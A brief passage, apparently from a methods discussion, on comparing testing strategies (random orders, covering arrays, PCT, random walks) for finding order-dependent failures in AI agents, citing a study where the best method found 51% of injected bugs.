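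The tables would also show whether each method's assumptions hold. If moving the lookups changes the failure rate by more than the variation between repeat runs, the lookups don't commute. If failures happen nearly every time their order occurs, an array should find more of them than random orders in a small number of runs. If most failures happen 30% of the time or less when their order occurs, random orders should do almost as well. Using recorded frequencies would work best only if failures occur mainly in common orders.

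Tasks with prerequisites need a separate, live comparison, because the agent's own decisions change which events occur. The experimenter could run PCT, a random walk and an array that respects the prerequisites, each with the same budget, and count from the trajectories which orders the agent received. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest varying the customer's request as well. Even the best of their six methods found only 51% of the injected bugs, partly because some bugs needed input data that none of the methods received.
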